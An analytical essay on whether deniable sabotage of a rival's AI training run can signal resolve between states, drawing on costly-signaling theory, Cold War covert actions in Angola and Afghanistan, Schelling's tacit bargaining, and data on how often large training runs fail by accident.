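# Signaling resolve through deniable actions, and what it means for the stability of the AI race

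## Resolve, secrecy and the AI race

States sometimes sabotage a rival's project and then deny it or say nothing. The usual explanation is that secrecy protects the attacker from blame and retaliation. Some scholars of international relations add that the victim may work out who did it and take the act as a warning. This matters for artificial intelligence because the United States and China both want the most capable systems, and some strategists want each side to deter the other by threatening sabotage, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

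In a hypothetical case, State A and State B lead the world in AI. A company in State A is about to start its largest training run yet, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. B's ambassador privately tells A's foreign minister that B regards the run as a bid for dominance and will not let it finish. A's government ignores the warning. The run collapses in its seventh week, and the saved copies of the half-trained model turn out to be useless. Nobody claims responsibility, and when reporters ask, B's foreign ministry says it knows nothing about it.

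A's cabinet meets that evening. The company's engineers have lost smaller runs to faulty hardware and think this could be another case. The security service keeps returning to the ambassador's warning. One minister wonders whether a third state that would welcome a quarrel between A and B was responsible. Even if B did it, its aim is unclear. B may want A to abandon the run or accept a limit on its size, or it may have had no message in mind and only wanted to gain half a year. A can rebuild, retaliate, negotiate or do nothing, but the cabinet doesn't know enough about the cause of the failure or B's aims to tell which is right.

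### What the cabinet is arguing about

State A most needs to know state B's resolve, meaning B's willingness to accept losses and risks to protect an interest. B might be strong enough to wreck every data center in A but lack the resolve to face the consequences. B's statements are poor evidence of its resolve, because a government that would never act has the same reason to sound determined as one that would. A therefore looks for a costly signal, an act that a less resolved state would not imitate because of the losses or risks involved.

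If B caused the collapse, it committed a deniable act, meaning a hostile act whose author does not admit it and can dispute responsibility. The American government made deniability a policy in June 1948, when a directive called NSC 10/2 required the CIA to plan its covert operations so that, if they came to light, "the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them" (quoted in the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*). The directive listed sabotage among these operations.

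A state can deny an act even when the denial is implausible. In 2014 Russian soldiers in uniforms without insignia fought alongside separatists in eastern Ukraine. Outside observers identified them quickly, but the Kremlin kept denying it for over a year. This was a nominally covert act, one that the state responsible denies despite public evidence. The collapse in State A would become one if A published convincing proof that B was responsible and B kept denying it. Until then A has a problem of attribution, which means judging who carried out an act and with what confidence. The level of confidence matters as much as the identity of the culprit because it affects which responses are reasonable. A government that is 60 percent sure might expel some diplomats, but a bombing would be reckless.

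A's next move will also affect how safe the rivalry is. Strategists judge this by two standards from the nuclear age, crisis stability and arms race stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can itself push a state into launching one. Arms race stability, for Acton, means that no similar fear gives either side a reason to build up its forces. Applied to AI, the terms are a little looser. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, and arms race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its program in response to the other.

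The collapsed run threatens both kinds of stability. If A expects more sabotage, it may want to disable B's data centers before B can act again. If A concludes that only a finished model is safe from interference, it will rebuild faster and hide the work better. Acton treats the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, and gives a case where the slower kind contributed to the faster. In early 1962 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike the previous summer. The news helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba.

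### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of costly signals, which distinguishes two kinds. A state sinks costs when it takes on a cost at the outset that it cannot recover, whatever its rival does; mobilizing troops is the usual example. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to carry out its threat. The second kind of signal can cost the state nothing if nobody challenges the threat.

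A made-up example illustrates how sinking costs is supposed to work. Suppose getting A to stop is worth 10 to a resolved B and 4 to a B that cares only a little. If a signal costs 6 and succeeds, the resolved B gains 4 and the less resolved B loses 2. Only the resolved B would send it, so A can infer resolve from seeing it. Either B would send a signal that costs 2, so A would learn nothing from it. In general, the cost *c* has to fall between the two values: *v*(low) < *c* < *v*(high).

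Sabotage fits this scheme badly because wrecking a training run also delays the rival, whereas burning money only shows that the owner could bear to lose it. Suppose the delay alone is worth 3 to either kind of B. The half-hearted B now gives up 6 to gain 7, so it goes ahead with the sabotage. The more useful the damage is in itself, the less A can conclude from it about B's resolve.

B's president could instead have tied their own hands by promising on television to stop the run. A leader who makes such a promise publicly and then backs down suffers politically at home, and political scientists call this damage audience costs. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which both leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down rise as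 the public confrontation goes on. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to give way. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

It is debatable how far this argument can be relied on. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes "two fervid debates", one over whether audience costs exist and the other over how anyone would find out. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledges that real leaders do not always follow that logic. The model also implies that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but that having the option to tie their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader for whom retreat would be too damaging is more convincing, but the danger is greater if the other side does not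 retreat either.

Real signals usually mix the two. Mobilizing troops costs money, but it also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes a later retreat less attractive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types: installment costs, which a state commits to paying in the future, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can offset by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, each of the four types made a threat more credible when the costs were high. When costs were low, only reducible costs helped, and a small sunk cost did no better than talk. If governments judge threats the way Quek's subjects did, a low-cost act of sabotage will not make a threat more credible.

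### Why a hidden act ought to say little

B did almost nothing that makes a threat believable in these models. Publicity makes it hard for a leader to back down, and B deliberately avoided it. B gave its warning in private and denied its other actions, so its leader can drop the demand next month without voters ever knowing.

Yet leaders have used hidden acts to send messages. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue that the costs and risks of covert action can show resolve, and they cite President Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. A White House memo supports them, at least on Nixon's intention. Dated March 2, 1969, it listed bombing enemy positions in Cambodia among the possible "signals" that the United States was ready to escalate in Vietnam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. Nixon started the bombing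 on March 17. It was secret from the American public but not from the people being bombed. The Paris peace talks still stayed deadlocked.

An obvious objection is that secrecy looks like a lack of commitment. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, a largely favorable review of Carson and Yarhi-Milo's paper, grants that covert action has drawbacks and risks, but points out that open action usually has more, so the target might conclude that the attacker was unwilling to accept them. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. In most of the covert cases, Washington avoided open action because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops, not because it feared a wider war. An adversary who took those operations as proof of deep commitment would have been wrong. O'Rourke also asks how a target can know that a covert operation is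 meant as a signal when states have many other reasons for secrecy, which is the same problem State A's cabinet faces.

### Who is racing

At the end of 2026 the leading contenders are American and Chinese. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies closing in. Estimates of the gap vary. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, since a small gap in scores can take months to close. Outsiders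 also can't see what a laboratory has not released. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but a foreign government could reasonably wonder what else such models can do. The deeper fear is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that it could find a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defense, which would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. They note that Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence at all,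 though it might start if it comes to believe that the United States is.

### Five steps from damage to message

For the collapsed run to work as a warning, a good deal has to go right in State A.

1. A notices the damage. This is easy when a run collapses, and much harder when the model merely comes out somewhat worse than its makers hoped. A real attack that the victim misses, or takes for normal operation, is a detection failure.
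2. A recognizes the damage as deliberate. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which A takes a fault or an accident for an attack and finds a message that nobody sent.
3. A traces the act to B. It may blame the wrong party, which is misidentification, and it may do so because a third state dressed up the attack as B's work, which is a false flag.
4. A reads the act as B intended. Knowing that B is angry does not tell A what would satisfy B.
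5. A answers, in a way that B can recognize. If A quietly shrinks its next run, B may never find out, and may strike again at a rival that has already given in.

If each of the five steps had an independent four-in-five chance of going right, all five would go right about one time in three. But the steps are not independent. The ambassador's warning makes the third and fourth easier, because it gave A a suspect and a demand in advance. It also makes the second harder, because after it any burnt-out power supply looks like an attack.

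The fourth step may have a limit that no amount of care can remove. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) presents an economic model of a sender who wants to pass on information secretly while keeping an innocent explanation available. In the model, when messages become steadily more or less likely as the underlying fact changes, the most informative schemes reveal at most whether that fact lies above or below a cutoff. The model is not about sabotage, and the analogy is loose. But it suggests that A might learn from a deniable act that B's resolve is above some threshold, without learning which training runs B would tolerate.

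A signal can fail even when nobody doubts who sent it. In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of US nuclear forces, including bombers and missile submarines. According to Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, Soviet intelligence was supposed to notice without becoming alarmed, and the public was not supposed to notice at all. They think Nixon wanted Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam, and a diary entry by the White House chief of staff, which records Henry Kissinger talking of "signal-type activity", supports them. But State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not determine whether that was the purpose or whether Nixon was warning the Soviet Union not to attack China, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

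The Soviet navy noticed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. Beyond that, the National Security Archive found little declassified evidence that the Soviets paid attention, and Moscow did not change its policy on Vietnam. It may have taken the alert for a bluff. The American commanders who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. On November 6 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the secretary of defense that the operation's success was hard to measure because its objectives were unknown.

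## How a covert act can show resolve

Carson and Yarhi-Milo think secret signals can do better than the nuclear alert of 1969. Most scholars before them had treated secrecy as uninformative, something leaders choose when they don't want to signal. In their theory, a covert act can inform a rival if the rival both understands the basic message (intelligibility) and believes it (credibility). Carson, writing for Good Authority in 2017, conceded that the record is mixed. The 1969 alert failed, but President Dwight Eisenhower's quiet movement of atomic-capable bombers during the Korean War may have helped bring about the armistice.

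Carson and Yarhi-Milo's theory depends on two audiences, local allies and strategic adversaries. A government that hides an operation from its voters usually can't hide it from the people it is helping or hurting. Adrian Hänni, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Contemporary History, writes in an essay for Centrum Balticum that covert action rarely stays completely secret, so leaders can make use of the part that shows. For example, Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea. According to a Lawfare review of Carson's later book on secret wars, rival powers often knew about each other's covert activity and helped keep it quiet so that the fighting would not spread.

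An adversary can notice a covert act without showing that it has. Kissinger later claimed that the White House had meant to acknowledge the first secret strike on Cambodia as soon as Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*. Hanoi did not protest. It obviously knew about the bombs, but a protest would have meant admitting that it had troops in Cambodia. Its silence left Washington unable to tell whether Hanoi had understood the message.

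Hänni also describes an audience that the 2017 theory leaves out, the attacker's own side. From the 1960s onward, the KGB's main purpose in killing Soviet intelligence defectors was to frighten others in the Soviet services who might be thinking of leaving. A foreign government that took such a killing as a message to itself would have been mistaken.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo, quoted in Manley's *Cyber in the Shadows* (2022), argue that a rival can understand an unstated message because covert action contains "salient, qualitative thresholds". A sponsor crosses one when it goes from sending a rebel group radios to sending rifles, and another when it sends soldiers. Intelligence services on both sides of the Cold War knew these steps and could see when a sponsor took the next one. Sabotage of AI programs has no such recognized steps yet. If B spoils a data set this year and destroys a room full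 of chips next year, A may see an escalation even though B considers the two acts equivalent.

### Why a rival might believe it

Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons why a covert act can be credible. The first is what Fearon calls sunk costs, which here are the money, weapons and people that go into the operation. But a bluff may require little of these. In the spring and summer of 1969, the Nixon administration ran a secret "mining readiness test", which was a ruse to make Hanoi think the United States was about to mine Haiphong harbor, according to the National Security Archive's *Movement and Madman* (2023). Nixon did have a real plan to mine and bomb North Vietnam that fall, but he called it off in October, so Hanoi would have been right to ignore the test.

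The second reason is the risk of counter-escalation, in which the victim or its patron hits back harder. Carson's example is Israel's covert strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007. Israel accepted a much higher risk of war and exposure to stop the project, while secrecy let Syria do little in response without losing face.

Third, a covert act can show resolve because it exposes the leader to political risk at home. A leader who runs a secret operation that the legislature or the public would oppose can lose a great deal if it comes out, and foreign governments that follow the country's politics know this. Fearon's audience costs arise when a leader backs down from a public threat, but here the public would punish the leader for acting at all, so the risk begins with the operation itself.

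### Angola

Carson and Yarhi-Milo tested the theory on Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, using recently declassified documents to trace what each side intended and what the others inferred. They found that both allies and adversaries noticed the operations and drew conclusions about resolve, and that all three mechanisms operated. The American records on Angola support these findings well for the ally but are much harder to interpret for the adversary.

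Portugal announced in late 1974 that it would give Angola independence, and three armed movements competed to rule it. The MPLA was Marxist and had Soviet and Cuban help. The FNLA's leader, Holden Roberto, took money from the CIA. The third and smallest movement, UNITA, was also anti-communist. Neither superpower thought Angola was particularly important in itself, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Kissinger, the secretary of state, cared about what other governments would conclude. If Angola went communist so soon after Vietnam, he argued, its neighbors would "assume that the US has no will" (quoted from the declassified record in Robb 2024, *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*).

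Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the neighbor that mattered most because the FNLA's supplies ran through it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a quarrel with Zaire, Kissinger told his staff that the country's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, seemed to have decided that friends of the United States were in trouble after Vietnam. Kissinger sent Ambassador Vance to reassure him. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for June 27, Vance later said he had left Mobutu with "a very clear indication" of the American leaning. Kissinger replied that this had not come through in the cables.

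According to Robb, Mobutu asked for a "concrete demonstration" that Washington was willing to defeat the MPLA, meaning more aid for Zaire and CIA weapons sent through Zaire to the MPLA's enemies. Otherwise he would drop the FNLA and accept an MPLA government. President Gerald Ford agreed and in July approved an operation called IA Feature. Its budget started at $6 million and reached $25 million by August. Zairian troops later fought beside the FNLA near the capital.

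This fits the theory closely. Mobutu discounted what Washington told him, named the costly act that would convince him, and kept fighting once he got it. But he also wanted the money. Robb thinks he was skillfully exploiting American anxiety, and a ruler doing that would have asked for the same things as one who doubted American resolve.

The Soviet and Cuban response fits the theory less well. In June the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA had warned that Moscow would match any increase in American support. Washington also knew that South Africa was helping the same movements and did not oppose it. South Africa sent its army into Angola in October. On November 4 Fidel Castro ordered a large Cuban intervention, which eventually grew to about 40,000 troops. Kissinger then suggested to the Soviet ambassador that both superpowers pull out so that neither would lose face. Moscow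 wasn't interested and sent more arms.

On December 18, 1975, Kissinger told Ford that Congress was about to cut off the operation just as the Soviets "begin to blink", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). This is the best evidence that the operation impressed the Soviets, but Kissinger was the policy's main advocate and had every reason to blame Congress for a failure. Soviet behavior that fall is also ambiguous, because Moscow could have sent more arms either because it thought Washington was serious and had to be outmatched, or because it thought Washington would quit first.

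Washington did quit first, when the Senate attached a ban on funding for the Angolan war to the defense budget. Half a year after Mobutu had asked for more than words, American officials were again offering him words. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Zaire*, they wanted to assure him that American determination had not diminished and mentioned that they still had some unspent funds.

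### Afghanistan

The Soviet Union and the United States took turns increasing their involvement in Afghanistan. The Bukovsky Archive's *Do What in Afghanistan (29 Jun ’79* Pb)* (2016) records the Soviet leadership's secret decision on June 29, 1979, to send a general and a group of officers to work inside the divisions and regiments of the Afghan army, which was losing ground to an insurgency. The United States had begun helping the insurgents but had not given them weapons. Spiers, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, told the secretary of state that the program had consisted of radio broadcasts and leaflets, along with some food, medicine and field radios for the guerrillas. On December 28, two days after Soviet troops marched in, the United States began supplying arms.

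The theory depends on thresholds like the move from radios to rifles, and Carson and Yarhi-Milo single out lethal aid as the credible indicator of resolve. Carson has written that President Jimmy Carter meant the arms, together with public protests, to show Moscow that he would punish it for the invasion. But the weapons that Spiers listed were Soviet-made, which protected the American denial and weakened the message. A Soviet officer who captured a Soviet rifle from a guerrilla could not tell from the rifle whether it came from the CIA or an Afghan deserter. Moscow had to infer the sponsor from other intelligence and from the timing, which in this case was a strong hint.

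Afghanistan is weaker evidence for the domestic mechanism than Angola. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned after the invasion that people would soon criticize the United States for doing nothing. When the public is demanding action, acting carries little political risk, so even a half-hearted leader might well do it. The arms were also useful apart from any message, since they killed Soviet soldiers at a modest price. A careful observer in Moscow could therefore have concluded that Washington was angry and saw a cheap opportunity, but not much about what it would sacrifice.

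Nor does showing resolve mean getting one's way. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

### Why secrecy can look timid

O'Rourke accepts that the mechanisms exist but points out that each can also suggest weak resolve. Covert operations cost less than open ones, and the government doesn't have to account for the money in public. A leader who worries that spending will trap the country in a commitment should therefore prefer to act covertly. States also often act covertly to lower the risk of a wider war, as Carson himself has argued elsewhere, so the choice may show caution. A leader who hides an operation from voters may expect them to hate it and may plan to drop it once it is exposed. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, described covert action as a way to ensure that "these things did not explode in the President's face".

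A rival also cannot tell from a covert operation how broad the other state's resolve is. That resolve may be limited to one country in one crisis, or it may be a general readiness to fight for the state's interests anywhere. O'Rourke finds the case studies circular at times, because a covert intervention seems to prove mainly that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Kissinger wanted the Angola operation to demonstrate American will in general, but Mobutu could safely conclude from the arms deliveries only that the CIA would deliver arms. State A's cabinet would have the same problem. If B secretly wrecked the training run, A would know that B was willing to do that, but not whether B would risk a war over the next one.

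Covert attempts at regime change also outnumbered overt ones, 66 to 6. In Guatemala in 1954, and in Chile between 1964 and 1973, American officials understood that an invasion was more likely to succeed, but they chose covert action because it was cheaper and less embarrassing. That choice hardly suggests deep commitment. O'Rourke also asks how states choose when signaling conflicts with the other uses of secrecy. An attacker that wants its victim to recognize it has to leave some trace, which makes surprise harder next time.

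### What else the leader could have done

Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that a covert act should often be compared with diplomacy or doing nothing, rather than with open action. When domestic politics or the danger of war keeps a leader from acting openly, observers know this, and the covert act looks bold to them next to those alternatives.

This explanation fits some of the 66 cases well. Washington ruled out open intervention against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies because it feared a third world war, and everyone could see why. The explanation doesn't fit Guatemala or Chile, where the United States could have intervened openly but preferred to avoid the consequences. O'Rourke asks how serious the consequences must be before they count as a real constraint. Without an answer, any government that is merely reluctant to act openly can appear constrained.

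Angola is a good test because Ford was constrained. South Vietnam had just fallen, an election was coming, and South Africa's presence meant that open support would also look like support for apartheid. Robb concludes that Ford would consider only covert help because he feared the political damage at home if the public found out. The reply succeeds on this point because Mobutu could see without secret intelligence that American troops weren't coming, so he could reasonably treat the weapons as close to the most that Ford could offer.

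But the domestic opposition that kept Ford from sending troops was still there after the weapons arrived, and it allowed the Senate to cut off the money. Anyone who took IA Feature as proof of resolve would have judged Ford and Kissinger correctly but overestimated the country's resolve. When the constraint is domestic opposition, acting despite it is impressive, but the same opposition makes the operation likely to end early. This problem is smaller when the constraint is fear of nuclear war, because that fear doesn't lead legislators to cut funding.

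### How much risk a signal needs

This example shows how risky a covert act has to be before a rival can learn anything from it. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real case. Suppose sabotage by B raises the chance that A gives up its training run by 0.4. A resolved B values that outcome at 100, and an unresolved B values it at 30. B loses 5 in any event by carrying out the sabotage, and another 50 if others expose and punish B, which happens with probability *q*.

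The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the resolved B and 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the unresolved one. Both face the same expected cost, 5 + 50*q*. As with any sunk cost, the signal separates the two only if its cost falls between these benefits:

12 < 5 + 50*q* < 40, which means 0.14 < *q* < 0.70.

| *q* | Expected cost | Net gain, resolved B | Net gain, unresolved B | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
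| 0 | 5 | 35 | 7 | Both |
| 0.10 | 10 | 30 | 2 | Both |
| 0.40 | 25 | 15 | −13 | Only the resolved B |
| 0.80 | 45 | −5 | −33 | Neither |

With perfect deniability, *q* is zero and B loses only 5 by sabotaging. Even an unresolved B would do it, so A can't infer resolve from the act. When punishment is almost certain, even a resolved B doesn't sabotage, so A has no act to interpret. A deniable act signals resolve only between these extremes, when the denial might fail and the attacker goes ahead anyway.

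Whether B is punished is a separate question from whether A privately knows that B did it. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, made this distinction at a Senate hearing in February 2018, saying that an adversary must know about American retaliation but the whole world need not. Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski, who report the exchange in Good Authority, agree that the method fails unless the victim knows who is responsible. So B wants A to be fairly sure that B did it while *q* stays below 0.70, and B may not manage both.

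The example fixes the chance that A gives in at 0.4, but in a real rivalry it would vary. It would fall if A didn't know who wrecked the run, since A would have little reason to give in to B, and rise if A decided that only a resolved B would take such a risk. At 0.2, the act separates the two types of B when *q* is between 0.02 and 0.30. At 0.8, any *q* above 0.38 separates them, because the resolved B would go ahead even if punishment were certain. A more effective signal is also more tempting to fake, so it has to carry more risk. The risk must also be higher when the damage itself is useful to B. If the delay to A's program is worth 3 to either type, the original range shifts up to between 0.20 and 0.76.

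The same example helps with the dispute over open action. Suppose again that covert sabotage raises the chance of A's yielding by 0.4, but leave out the value of the delay and set *q* at 0.3, so that the sabotage has an expected cost of 20. Suppose B can also attack openly, which raises the chance of A's yielding by 0.8 but always brings punishment, for a total cost of 55. If B values success at 100, it gains 25 by attacking openly and 20 by acting covertly, so it attacks openly. If B values success at 60, it would lose 7 by attacking openly and gain 4 by acting covertly, so it acts covertly. At 30, B does nothing. When A sees covert sabotage, it can therefore infer that B values success at between 50 and 87.5, because B would do nothing below that range and attack openly above it.

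That is O'Rourke's objection in numbers. If the open option is unavailable, a B that values success at 100 also chooses covert sabotage, so A can conclude only that B values success at more than 50. This is what Carson and Yarhi-Milo have in mind. In both versions, the covert act shows more resolve than doing nothing would. Whether it also shows a limit to B's resolve depends on what B believed it could do openly, which A may have to guess.

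Cyber operations may fall below the range. In 2016 the Obama administration answered Russian election interference partly by planting code in sensitive Russian systems where Moscow was bound to find it. Carson, in Good Authority, thought Moscow probably understood the message but was less sure that Moscow believed it. A single cyber operation seems to demand little of the sender, so its credibility would have to come from risk, and Moscow might have seen only an empty gesture by an outgoing president. Manley, drawing on earlier work, notes that governments strong enough to punish cyberattacks often lack the motivation to do so, which would keep *q* low. According to the Atlantic Council's *Borghard in The Washington Post* (2021), Erica Borghard and Jacqueline Schneider consider it misguided to describe cyber operations as signals of resolve.

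Poznansky and Perkoski are more hopeful, arguing that these operations gain credibility from both the risk and the reputation for cyberpower that they build. That reputation would help B if A doubted B's skill. But after a frontier training run collapsed, A would have few such doubts and would still have to judge how much B was prepared to lose.

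## How a target tells a warning from an accident

State A can't judge B's resolve until it realizes that somebody has sent it a message. Governments that aren't speaking to each other have gotten such messages across before through tacit communication, conveying limits or demands by their conduct without stating them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how this can work.

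Schelling gave puzzles to a small and admittedly unscientific sample of people. In one, two commanders want as much territory as possible but don't want to fight. Each draws a line on the same map without talking to the other, and they avoid a clash only if the lines match. Of the 22 people who played one of the commanders, 14 drew the line along the river. Across both sides, 15 players ignored the river, and they drew 14 different lines. The map also had several roads, but a player couldn't guess which one the other would pick. An obvious choice like the river is called a focal point. It may be unfair to one side, but it works if each side expects the other to choose it.

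Focal points tend to be differences of kind, because an amount has no natural stopping place. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that when governments bargain through deeds, "there is little room for fine print" (excerpted in Isegoria, *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). In his view, the tacit agreement on poison gas in the Second World War was "no gas" because the two sides could hardly have settled on any other rule without talking. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. American aid to the French in Indochina was limited to equipment, with no troops, and that limit was easy to recognize, whereas a promise to send only a few troops would have been much harder to convey.

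Extra detail can also obscure a message. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most split it equally. B can perhaps convey "stop this run" by wrecking a training run, but it has little chance of conveying "you may go on training, but only at two-thirds of this size."

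### Which lines could both sides see?

Covert action during the Cold War had conventional labels as well as the steps from radios to rifles to soldiers. China called the regular troops it sent to Korea "volunteers." In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist Stacie Goddard notes that governments used such labels to show they wanted others to treat an intervention as covert. She also notes that Carson's book leaves open why these conventions exist. Without that explanation, it is hard to say how anyone would create one for AI. The United States and China also have no shared history of sabotaging each other's training runs and learning what the other side tolerates.

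The simplest limits on AI development are hard to check from outside. "No training toward superintelligence" is all-or-nothing, like "no gas" in war, but B can't easily tell what a training run is for. B may be able to estimate a run's size from the number of chips and the electricity they use, but size is a matter of degree. A round number might serve as a limit, since Schelling found that round numbers attract agreement, but somebody would probably have to propose one explicitly.

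Limits on the sabotage itself look more promising. Both sides could recognize a rule against killing people or damaging the public power grid, and both would probably notice if someone broke it.

B can also make its meaning clearer through its choice of target. Schelling observed that governments tend to answer in kind. If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington thought first of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. By the same custom, wrecking the training run that B objected to would link the damage to the objection more clearly than causing a blackout in another city.

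The first few incidents would matter a great deal. Schelling thought that not using nuclear weapons in Korea had set a precedent that made later restraint easier to expect. He also warned that failing to coordinate on the first try might spoil the chances of agreeing on any limit.

### What people expect to see

Conventions help only if people interpret them in the same way. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) argued that decision-makers tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' course was consistent with both a breakout and an invasion, and the invasion took both countries by surprise. The same tendency could explain why State A's engineers suspect the hardware while its security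 service suspects State B.

Jervis did not think explaining away contrary information was necessarily irrational, because nobody can change their theory every time a fact doesn't fit. But he noted that people do it more easily when the information arrives bit by bit. A dozen small acts of sabotage spread over a year could therefore make less of an impression than a single large one, even if together they did more damage.

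Senders also make mistakes, because they know what pattern to look for in their own behavior and assume that others see it. During the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany each wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew the reasons for its own exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them. Their bombers were also less accurate than they thought, so neither government realized what its own attacks looked like from the ground. B could make the same mistake if a disruption meant for one training run spread to a hospital's computers.

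Even a warning in words can fail between allies. On November 27, 1941, Washington told General Walter Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action," meaning an attack from outside. Short had been worrying about sabotage and thought the message was about that. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes how President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan in 1907 and 1908 so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British concluded instead that Roosevelt needed restraining.

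Two of Jervis's other hypotheses suggest that A and B would both learn the wrong lessons from sabotage. Governments tend to see a rival as more centralized and coordinated than it is, so A may treat unrelated faults as parts of a plan. Governments also overestimate their own influence when a rival does what they want. If A's company made its next run smaller to save money, B might conclude that sabotage works.

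### Accidents in AI training

AI training often fails in ways that sabotage could resemble. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job at Meta. The job used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the interruptions, software bugs caused 48 of them, and seven had no known cause. The paper estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. At that rate, State A's run would have failed almost 4,000 times in the seven weeks before it collapsed.

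A simple calculation in *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar figure for network links alone. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose one after about 26 minutes. Failures were less frequent in smaller clusters. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

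Most of these failures do little harm. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93 percent of training time for the Gemini 2.5 model was productive. When part of the system fails, training now continues on the remaining chips after a delay of tens of seconds, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A saboteur who stopped a few machines would probably send no message, because the software would work around the loss before any official heard about it.

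Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, is harder to diagnose. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the cause is usually a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after enough wear. In 2023 Google expected such errors to affect its training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). In the Meta job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, and engineers needed several hours to several days to find the causes. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers traced this to a faulty machine, though someone looking for sabotage might have found it suspiciously precise.

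Automatic detectors help, but they miss some errors and raise false alarms. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes one that caught 71 percent of deliberately inserted errors in one small model and 63 percent in another. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 training steps without inserted errors. Steps take about 20 seconds in Meta's system, so seven weeks of training would take about 212,000 steps and, at that rate, produce about 130 false alarms. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single alarm, but A would still need some other way to decide which alarms to investigate.

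The same symptom can also have several causes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use. Infrastructure caused 21 and the engineers' own code caused 41.

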